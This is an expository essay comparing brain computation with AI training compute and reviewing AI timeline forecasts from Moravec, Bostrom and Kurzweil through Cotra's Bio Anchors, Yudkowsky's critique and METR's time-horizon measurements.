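Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, training would take a hundred times as much computation, and the loss would fall to 1.81. The part of the loss above the 1.69 floor would fall from 0.25 to 0.12, so halving the avoidable error takes about a hundredfold increase in computation.

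The formula predicts loss very well, but it doesn't predict what a model can do at a loss of 1.94 or 1.81. In *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2017 blog post about the timeline from mouse to Einstein, considers why size should help at all. His best guess is that brains and models have to store more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron serves several concepts at once. With more neurons, the concepts interfere less. A friend of his adds that a larger network can represent more candidate patterns at once and is more likely to find one that nearly works. Both ideas are speculative, and neither predicts how much ability a tenfold increase would add.

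Algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods, keeps changing the relation between computation and intelligence. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the rates in that range, the computation needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Over ten years, this would compound to a factor of about 400 at the low end and about 17 million at the high end.

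Gundlach and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a single rate exists. They started from an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, then tested the main inventions of the period on small models. The gains they measured, combined with those reported by others, came to less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest seems to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. When they included this effect, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain at the largest scale. A developer with a small computer would have gained far less from the same inventions.

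Ranking models by computation can be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, but Epoch AI says it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI put more effort into a later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and gets rewarded for good answers, and it could do more of this with a smaller model.

### Bees and image classifiers

Comparing an animal with a machine requires a task that both can do. Zhang and colleagues (2004) trained honeybees to fly through a maze with three chambers. Near the entrance, a bee saw a sample picture. Further on it faced four pictures, and the one that matched the sample led to sugar water. Each bee learned to choose the identical picture over three days and about 80 rewarded visits. The experimenters then replaced the identical picture with a different one of the same kind. The kinds were star-shaped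 flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although nobody had trained them to sort pictures by kind.

A research intern at Open Philanthropy compared this result with that of an image classifier built by Lee and colleagues (2019). Given one example from each of five categories, the classifier assigns a new picture to the right category 72.8% of the time. With five options instead of four, the bees would have scored perhaps 55%.

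The bee and the classifier differ much more in computation. The classifier uses about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. For the bee, the intern used Carlsmith's method and counted only the third of the brain that handles vision and learning, which gives 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. If a bee takes five seconds to decide, it uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, about a thousand times as much as the classifier.

Several things make the comparison unfair to the bee. Five seconds is a guess. The pictures were so far away that a bee would have seen them at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels. The classifier's developers built and trained it for this one task, and the calculation leaves out the training. A bee also uses the same brain to fly, navigate and find food. One reader suggested allowing for the bee's wider range of abilities by dividing the factor of 1,000 by about 50, which leaves 20. Brain estimates are uncertain by a factor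 of a hundred in either direction. That is enough to explain a gap of 20 but not one of 1,000, since an estimate a hundred times lower would still have the bee using ten times as much computation as the classifier.

The experiment somewhat supports the idea that similar amounts of computation produce similar performance on a narrow task. But a computer that ran this classifier and matched a bee's FLOP/s would count as equivalent to one bee brain, even though it had almost none of a bee's abilities.

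### Parameters, synapses and words

People also compare a model's parameters with a brain's synapses, since training adjusts the parameters much as experience changes the synapses. The part of a bee's brain used for learning has about a billion synapses, and some AI researchers have half-jokingly proposed the bee as a unit for a billion parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters, or 175 bees, which is about the number of synapses in the forebrain of a hedgehog or a quail. Google's PaLM had 540 billion, about the number of synapses in a chinchilla's forebrain. The human cortex has about 140 trillion synapses.

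One reason to treat a synapse and a parameter as equal is that a synapse's strength carries about five bits of information, and models still work well with their parameters compressed to eight bits or even four. The animal figures are rougher because they assume that every species has 7,000 synapses per neuron.

The results are hard to take seriously as a measure of intelligence because GPT-3 and hedgehogs can do such different things. GPT-3 could write an essay, while a hedgehog can feed itself and stay out of danger. The number of parameters also doesn't determine by itself what a model can do. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had a quarter as many parameters as its earlier Gopher model but outperformed it, because DeepMind trained it on much more text. Developers can make up for a smaller size with longer training, which an animal with a fixed lifespan can't do to the same extent.

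Models are trained on far more words than any person hears. *Hostages* puts the training text of the largest models at about 10¹³ words or tokens, and the number of words a person encounters by adulthood at 10⁸ to 10⁹. If children hear words at a steady rate until 18, a five-year-old has heard between 28 million and 280 million. The largest models' training text is between 36,000 and 360,000 times as large.

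Words are only a small part of what a child takes in, so comparing word counts may exaggerate how much more efficiently children learn. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has compared brains and models in detail, estimates that a human brain learns from about 10¹⁶ bits of data of all kinds, a thousand times more than the roughly 10¹³ bits used to train Chinchilla. But much of the brain's data comes through the eyes, and blind children also learn to talk, so most of it can't be essential for language. Children probably do learn language from less data than models need, but nobody can say with much confidence how much less.

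### What "child level" would mean

"Child level" is a useful description of people because children acquire abilities in roughly the same order. Someone who hears that a girl is five can guess that she runs, draws, argues and asks questions but can't do algebra. Machines acquire abilities in a different order, so we can't make the same guesses about a machine described as "child level".

In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the best program for the board game Go won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. Computers of the same generation could beat the world champion at chess but were worse than a child at Go. In 2016, a Go program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

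Language models now have much broader abilities, and the mismatch has become stranger. They can do expert work that no five-year-old could do. *Hostages*, which a mathematician wrote in November 2026, describes models that prove theorems and write his colleagues' programs. Some mathematics journals have temporarily stopped accepting submissions because AI has made papers so easy to produce. The mathematician doubts that the models can yet create new theories or pose essentially new problems, though he expects that they will. Claude's improvements to a 1996 chess program, mentioned earlier, are another example of expert work.

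*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews how psychologists have divided intelligence into several abilities. One common division is between solving unfamiliar problems and using accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary. Children have little accumulated knowledge, while chatbots have more than any adult. Pothos and Widdows think that chatbots exceed people in nearly all measures of processing, including speed and memory, and that their remaining limits come from lacking a body and, apparently, awareness. Without a body, a chatbot can't tie a shoelace or catch a ball. Averaging its ability to write proofs like a research mathematician with its inability to catch a ball might rate it as "a child", but that rating would describe neither ability.

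### The ladder from mouse to Einstein

The idea that machines progress from mouse to chimpanzee to child assumes a single scale of intelligence with known distances between these points. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that people get the distances wrong. Because we deal only with other people in everyday life, the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. His much longer scale puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end, and leaves the rest for minds that could exist but don't yet.

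His main evidence is that Einstein and the village idiot had the same brain parts, with at most minor genetic differences. The distance between them is therefore tiny compared with the distance from either to a chimpanzee. He also thinks that evolution left the brain poorly suited to abstract thought. It needs trillions of synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers, which suggests that a better design could go much further. On a scale of intelligence that includes such designs, even the step from chimpanzee to human is short.

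When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Their disagreement is partly about what the line measures. Yudkowsky uses distance along it to show differences in brain design. If the line showed achievement instead, the step from chimpanzee to human would be enormous, even though the two brains are built alike, and the step from an average physicist to Einstein might be large too.

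Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing at first, then checked it against the history of AI. If the range of human intelligence is narrow, machines should cross it quickly. But chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, according to figures collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Alexander considered several explanations for this.

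Grace's own explanation is that people differ in intelligence because each carries a different set of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, so the spread among people is little evidence of how hard it is to build a mind. Alexander thought this left the main puzzle unsolved, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

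He also considered that brains might be badly suited to chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow despite the fast hardware. People may play chess in a similar way, with some able to use much more of their brain's power than others. This would explain the wide range of human skill at chess. It fits driving less well. Brains evolved to recognise objects and move among them, yet self-driving cars in 2017 had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

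Perhaps those cars were far better than people at some parts of driving, such as judging distances, and far worse at others, such as coping with ice, and their average happened to fall within the human range. Alexander found it suspicious that this would happen so often. His readers had a good answer, which is that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance, and so not in tasks like spreadsheet calculations, where computers are far ahead.

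The remaining possibility is that the range of human intelligence really is wide. Alexander imagines an IQ scale for all animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the progress from mouse to Einstein would then take place among humans. He looked for real numbers in the encephalization quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2). The quotient therefore supports both pictures of how intelligence is spaced, and nothing in biology determines whether to compare the values by ratio or by difference.

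Some people have tried to test Yudkowsky's ladder of intelligence on language models. If GPT-2, from 2019, was at a chimpanzee's level and GPT-4, from 2023, was above the village idiot's, then a model at Einstein's level should have followed within a year or so. More than three years after GPT-4, language models still don't seem able to come up with new theories. But this counts against Yudkowsky only if GPT-2 was at a chimpanzee's level, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a program that only wrote paragraphs of English.

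### Cannell's case for total training computation

Cannell thinks brains and AI models fit on one scale. He proposes that a system's ability is roughly proportional to *C* × *T*, the computation it does per second multiplied by the time it spends learning. For a model, this is its training compute, and for an animal, it is the computation its brain does over its learning period. The rule applies only to systems with efficient designs and enough memory for what they learn. The table gives some of his estimates.

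| System | Total operations while learning |
|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans* | 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

The order looks sensible, and the rule explains why a language model can do so much more with words than a hedgehog that has as many synapses as the model has parameters. Training the model took far more computation than a hedgehog's brain performs in its lifetime. The rule also doesn't require the human brain to have any special feature. Cannell argues that the human brain is a primate brain made larger and given a longer childhood. Evolution had too little time since the split from other apes to invent a new design, and biologists have found no sign of one. On his account,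 language set humans apart by letting each person learn from the experience of earlier generations as well as their own. This agrees well with Herrmann's finding that toddlers outperform apes in the skills needed to learn from others.

More computation goes with more intelligence only if the computation is used for learning. Cannell's list includes the computers that ran the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They did 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 5,000 times his figure for a human, but learned nothing. He excludes them from the scale by setting their memory and data set to zero.

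Cannell's ranking is also partly a matter of opinion. He placed an AI model that plays Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven, and at first wrote that it played as well as trained people. An organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI objected, and Cannell narrowed the claim to the model's ability to craft diamond tools. The organiser still rated the model well below a cat, because a game world is far less varied than the real one. A rule that predicts such rankings is hard to test when two people who know the model well can disagree about which animals it beats.

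Comparing chimpanzees with children also gives evidence against the rule. A thirty-year-old chimpanzee has a third as many neurons as a five-year-old child, but its brain has done nearly twice as much total computation. Cannell could answer that the child has learned from better data, thanks to language, but then total computation doesn't explain the difference in intelligence by itself.

Grok 4, a newer model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 50 times Cannell's figure for a human. If ability were proportional to training computation, Grok 4 should have been far ahead of people in general, and in 2025 it wasn't. The rule could still hold if the brain does a hundred times more computation than Cannell assumed, which is within the usual uncertainty, or if present designs learn less from each operation than brains do. Cannell expected that some new algorithms might be needed.

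## Drawing dates for human-level AI from brain comparisons

Forecasters have used brain estimates since the 1970s to predict when machines will match people. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a brain estimate.
2. Choose a kind of machine and extend the past growth of its speed into the future.
3. Find the year in which its speed reaches the estimate.
4. Add an assumption about software, for instance that researchers will have the right programs by then, or ten years later.

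Bostrom's 1998 paper is a good example because it gives all its inputs. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom's lower estimate for the brain, taken from Moravec, was 10¹⁴, which is 67 times as fast, or about six doublings away. Supercomputers would reach that speed at the start of 2004 if their speed doubled every 12 months, and at the start of 2007 if it doubled every 18 months. Bostrom wrote "between 2004 and 2008". His upper estimate of 10¹⁷ is sixteen doublings away, which gives about 2014 or 2022. He wrote 2015 and 2024, slightly later than his inputs imply.

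A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or three to five years. Carlsmith's full range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, covers 13 to 20 years. The uncertainty is therefore tolerable in a forecast that covers several decades, even though it is too large to distinguish a chimpanzee's brain from a child's.

The hardware trend does not support the software assumption, because it does not show how long it takes to write a program. Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by 2012. He also allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to machines as fast as the best supercomputers.

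### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec changed his dates several times, partly because he kept revising how much anyone would spend. In the early 1970s he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second. By his own account, he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million single-chip computers. By the end of the decade he expected it to take about 20 years, provided people put as much effort into AI as the weapons laboratories put into their computers.

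In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10¹³ operations per second. He forecast that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that a $10,000 computer would do so between 2020 and 2030.

Ten years later Moravec had raised the estimate to 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what a person can do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. Going from a 100-MIPS personal computer to 100 million MIPS takes 20 doublings, or 20 years at the yearly doubling he observed. At the 21-month doubling time that Epoch AI has measured for AI chips since 2023, it would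 take 35 years.

Moravec expected machines to match people at some abilities only well after the hardware arrived. He compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The flood had reached the foothills by the 1990s, and he thought it would cover the peaks by about 2050.

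Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, made a more exact forecast in 2001. As Yudkowsky recounts it, he put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that in 2023. By 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy ten billion times as much computing power, which implies a doubling about every nine months. At a talk a few years later, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would stay the same once machines as intelligent as people were designing the computers. Kurzweil replied that the machines' research was what would keep the trend the same.

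### Whether slow computers held AI back

Moravec argued that hardware sets the pace of AI, and that the field had achieved so little by the 1990s because its programs hadn't benefited from the growth in computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but shrinking budgets kept AI programs at about 1 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

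Moravec wrote that programs for reading printed text then became good at about 10 MIPS, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS. He also cited EQP, a program that ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer in 1996 and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. These examples fit his thesis, but researchers had also spent thirty years working on programs, and a single history can't show how much of the progress came from that work and how much from faster computers.

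The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he pointed out, the field would speed up if someone gave supercomputers to a few researchers and fired the rest. If it was the most powerful computer any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that it had also stayed near 1 MIPS, but Hanson thought some laboratories had owned much faster machines before 1990.

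Moravec answered that such machines had been little use. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the computer on his desk ran at 20. To deal with the other half of the question, he built a small model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and so does each one's 100-MIPS computer. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year, so they succeed in year 20. If ten researchers share the whole computer budget, each has a hundred times as much power and the hardware is ready in year 14. (Moravec left out the salaries saved, which would nearly double the computing again and bring the date forward by another year.)

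Moravec didn't believe that ten people could build human-level AI, because AI takes a lot of trial and error. Hanson replied that in that case the model was incomplete, since it didn't include how many trials AI needs or how the number of trials depends on people and machines. If adding workers never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers. He maintained only that computing power was the limit under the conditions at the time.

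Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec called this a giant mistake, arguing that most human thinking is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of both knowledge and computing. Language models have since provided evidence for his view, because they get their knowledge from training on huge amounts of text, which takes a lot of computing.

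Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, objected that speed is only one of the conditions necessary for human-level AI. An earlier AI project had promised machines that made many logical inferences per second, but little came of it. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is a thousandth the size of a person's, and AI programs had been running on only a hundred-millionth of the computing power he thought human intelligence requires.

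### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. People usually call her 169-page report "Bio Anchors", because it anchors its estimates to several quantities from biology. It forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

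Cotra compared a brain with the computing needed to train a program, whereas Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil had compared it with the computing needed to run a finished one. By 2020 developers trained their most capable programs instead of writing the rules by hand. As with the chess programs, a computer that could run the finished program might be far too slow to train it.

Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into every robot. But he didn't account for these computers when he estimated his dates.

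The simplest biological estimate of training compute is the lifetime total introduced earlier, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. A five-year-old has lived for 5 × 3.16 × 10⁷ = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds and has roughly an adult's computing power, so the child's total is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table compares these totals with training compute. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's published estimates.

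| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | In five-year-olds | In lives of a billion seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 130 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3,200 | 500 |

By this measure, AI passed a five-year-old's total computation in 2020 and an adult's by 2023. GPT-3 still lacked a child's abilities, since it couldn't see, move or learn from the day's events.

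A higher estimate of the brain's computing power delays the date when training compute passes a brain's lifetime total. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a five-year-old's brain has used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as training GPT-4 took. A whole life takes 10²⁶ FLOP, less than training Grok 4 took. Even at 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely to be necessary, a life takes 10³⁰ FLOP. Training compute would reach that less than five years after Grok 4 if it kept growing fivefold a year.

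The lifetime total may be far too low as a training requirement because evolution has already shaped the structure of a child's brain and how it learns, whereas developers start most training runs from random numbers.

Cotra's highest case therefore counts evolution too, by adding up the computation of all the animal brains that ever lived. Most of that computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms that exist in enormous numbers. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for the total, while other accounts of her report give 10⁴¹. Another case bases the model's size on the amount of information in the human genome.

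Her central cases assume a model about as large as a brain and ask how much training it would need. The answer depends on how long the model has to act before it can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, but running a company may take a year to give any. The calculation is roughly:

training compute = running speed × length of one example × number of examples

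Yudkowsky's critique of Cotra's report quotes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the speed and 10¹³ for the number of examples. With examples one second long, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP. With examples a week long it takes 6 × 10³⁴, and with examples a year long 3 × 10³⁶. These products leave out the wide ranges Cotra put around each number, but they show how much an estimate based on the same brain can vary with the length of an example. Training on year-long examples takes about 30 million times as much computation as training on one-second examples.

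Cotra weighted the cases and combined them. She then projected how much computing developers could afford each year, from their spending, the price of computing and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the amount needed. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022). In 2022 she moved her median date earlier, to about 2040.

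She also checked her estimates against animals. She argued that if they were ten orders of magnitude too low, the AI models of 2020 should have been nowhere near the abilities of a fruit fly, and if they were ten orders too high, the models should have been as capable as primates. The check rules out only enormous errors, because the earlier comparison of bees with image classifiers was uncertain by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

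### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021, in a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He mainly argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought it was the same mistake to predict its arrival from when computers match the brain's operations per second, and that this seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

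He divided the timing of human-level AI into three parts: how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware is needed at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to plot and the second is much harder, and he thought we know almost nothing about the third. Even a careful forecast of hardware growth covers only the first part.

Knowledge also tends to accumulate, so the hardware needed for human-level AI keeps falling. He suggested that people knew so little in 1960 that the only sure way to create a mind would have been to simulate evolution on an impossibly large computer. Training methods discovered since then had reduced the computing power needed by perhaps ten orders of magnitude. He expected further discoveries to bring it closer to the amount needed to run one brain, or below it, but said nobody could predict when they would come.

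He added that forecasts always seem to put AI about thirty years away, a pattern known as Platt's law after the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's median date was roughly thirty years after her report, which fitted the pattern suspiciously well.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He had already defended a modest reading of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On this reading, Cotra's method estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI will become affordable. Somebody will then take that route or a cheaper one, so the date is a soft upper limit, and new discoveries can only make AI arrive sooner. Karnofsky quoted similar passages from the report, although Cotra, after allowing for delays from other causes, treated the result as a rough central estimate.

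The limit holds only if the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky doubted it would, because he suspected that a model built exactly like GPT-3 but scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky, but developers have also changed how they train and use them, so nobody has tested the exact design Yudkowsky had in mind.

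Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for forecasts based on computation. For example, AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, and show insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect.

This is a good answer to the analogy, and the measured relation between training compute and performance supports it. But that relation shows only that more computation makes models better, not that they reach human level at the amount a brain uses. Yudkowsky may still be right to object to using the brain as a threshold, even if he was wrong to dismiss computation as a measure.

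Karnofsky replied that the data fit Platt's law only loosely and that his own median estimate was 40 years away, while others who had read the same report expected transformative AI within 15 years. He also thought "a few decades" had been a sensible forecast for the past few decades. If AI reaches human level around 2030, a forecast made in 2000 that it was 30 years away will have been right.

### How the forecasts turned out

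The table compares the hardware dates with what happened by late 2026.

| Forecast | Date given | What happened | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ in a supercomputer | About 2010 | Several machines had passed it by the early 2000s | Robot vehicles with a guppy's computing power, by his own rating |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005 | No dramatic breakthrough in general AI, as he noted that year |
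| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁷ in a supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Fugaku had passed it by 2020 | GPT-3 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | Missed | GPT-4 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ in a home computer | Before 2030 | Not yet due | Models that prove theorems, in 2026 |

The forecasts for supercomputers were largely accurate. Kurzweil's was too high, since even Nvidia's H100, which costs far more than $1,000, reaches only a twentieth of his figure in 16-bit arithmetic. Whether Moravec's forecast for home computers was right may depend on the precision of the arithmetic. At the rough price-performance figure for 2026, $1,000 buys about 4 × 10¹² operations per second, a twenty-fifth of what he expected, but low-precision arithmetic can be more than a hundred times as fast as 64-bit on the same machine.

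None of the crossings produced human-level AI. Developers are still working on it more than twenty years after a supercomputer passed Moravec's figure for the brain. The recipe could not predict this delay, because it depends on the software assumption.

The forecasters were also wrong about how progress would come. Bostrom guessed that the principles for brainlike software would be known by 2012, and AlexNet started the boom in neural networks that year. But he expected the breakthrough to come from neuroscience, and he thought backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, would not work well for large ones. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

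Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive only once computers were cheap. When a reader asked why nobody would spend $20 million to build it sooner, he replied that it would really cost hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay off. Companies have since spent far more than that on computing clusters larger than any public supercomputer.

Karnofsky still finds Moravec's record impressive. Most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight, and if it arrives in the next decade or two, Moravec's range of 2010 to 2020 will look much better than their view. This is a fair judgement of Moravec's timing and of his view that AI would improve as its hardware did. But it only weakly supports his estimate of the brain's computing power, because an estimate a hundred times higher would have made the predicted date only seven to ten years later and would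 look just as good today.

Cotra's report is easier to score because each of its inputs can be checked separately. Tom Davidson updated it in 2023, adding the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander relies on John Crox's evaluation of that update. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computing. They expected "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox used Epoch AI's data and found that it had grown 10.7-fold a year.

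That difference is enough to explain the late date. Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, or 0.56 of an order of magnitude, closing it takes 22 years from 2020. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes 12 years. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030.

Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, partly because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no model can yet do. The later data suggest about 200% a year. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist had criticised her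 for that, but his main objection was that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that she had used single values instead of ranges for inputs like this one, which made the result look more certain than it was.

Alexander concludes that the method nearly worked but that one bad input spoiled it. He notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with tasks of hours to days would hardly have changed the date. He also sees no change in AI since 2020 large enough to count as the new approach Yudkowsky expected.

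*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. It argues that models that use more computation to think before answering are just the sort of change Yudkowsky meant, because they improve without a matching increase in training compute. It also objects to averaging the anchors. When an estimate is the product of five numbers, each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is usually within a factor of five. This fails when one of the numbers has no connection with the answer, and the essay cites the nematodes as a clear sign of that, since their computation had no bearing on how humans evolved.

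The essay is right that a high anchor and a low anchor don't become informative just because their errors offset each other. Alexander has the better case on growth, because effective compute and ability did rise together. He says the corrected date of 2030 matches what people now expect, but that doesn't settle the argument, because current expectations could be wrong and 2030 hasn't arrived yet.

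The dispute mattered in practice because Open Philanthropy used such dates when deciding what to fund. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complains that the organization promoted Cotra's dates over better views. He had himself given even odds on 2030 in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, though not entirely seriously.

### What forecasters use now

Recent forecasts still extrapolate the growth in computing power, but most no longer rely on comparisons with the brain. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's model but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimates of how much computation human-level AI needs. His estimates are also judgements, but they can draw on what models of known size can already do, which nobody could observe in 1998.

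Another approach is to measure ability directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. Forecasters extrapolate the growth of this horizon much as Moravec extrapolated the growth of MIPS, and they still have to choose a threshold. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, Kokotajlo's group, guesses that AI could start to improve itself in earnest when the horizon is between a few weeks and a few months.

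This avoids converting neurons into FLOP/s, but the tasks are mostly in software, and METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models have already reached that length.

Cotra now works at METR and uses time horizons for her own forecasts. In January 2026 she published predictions for the rest of the year. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative by early March.
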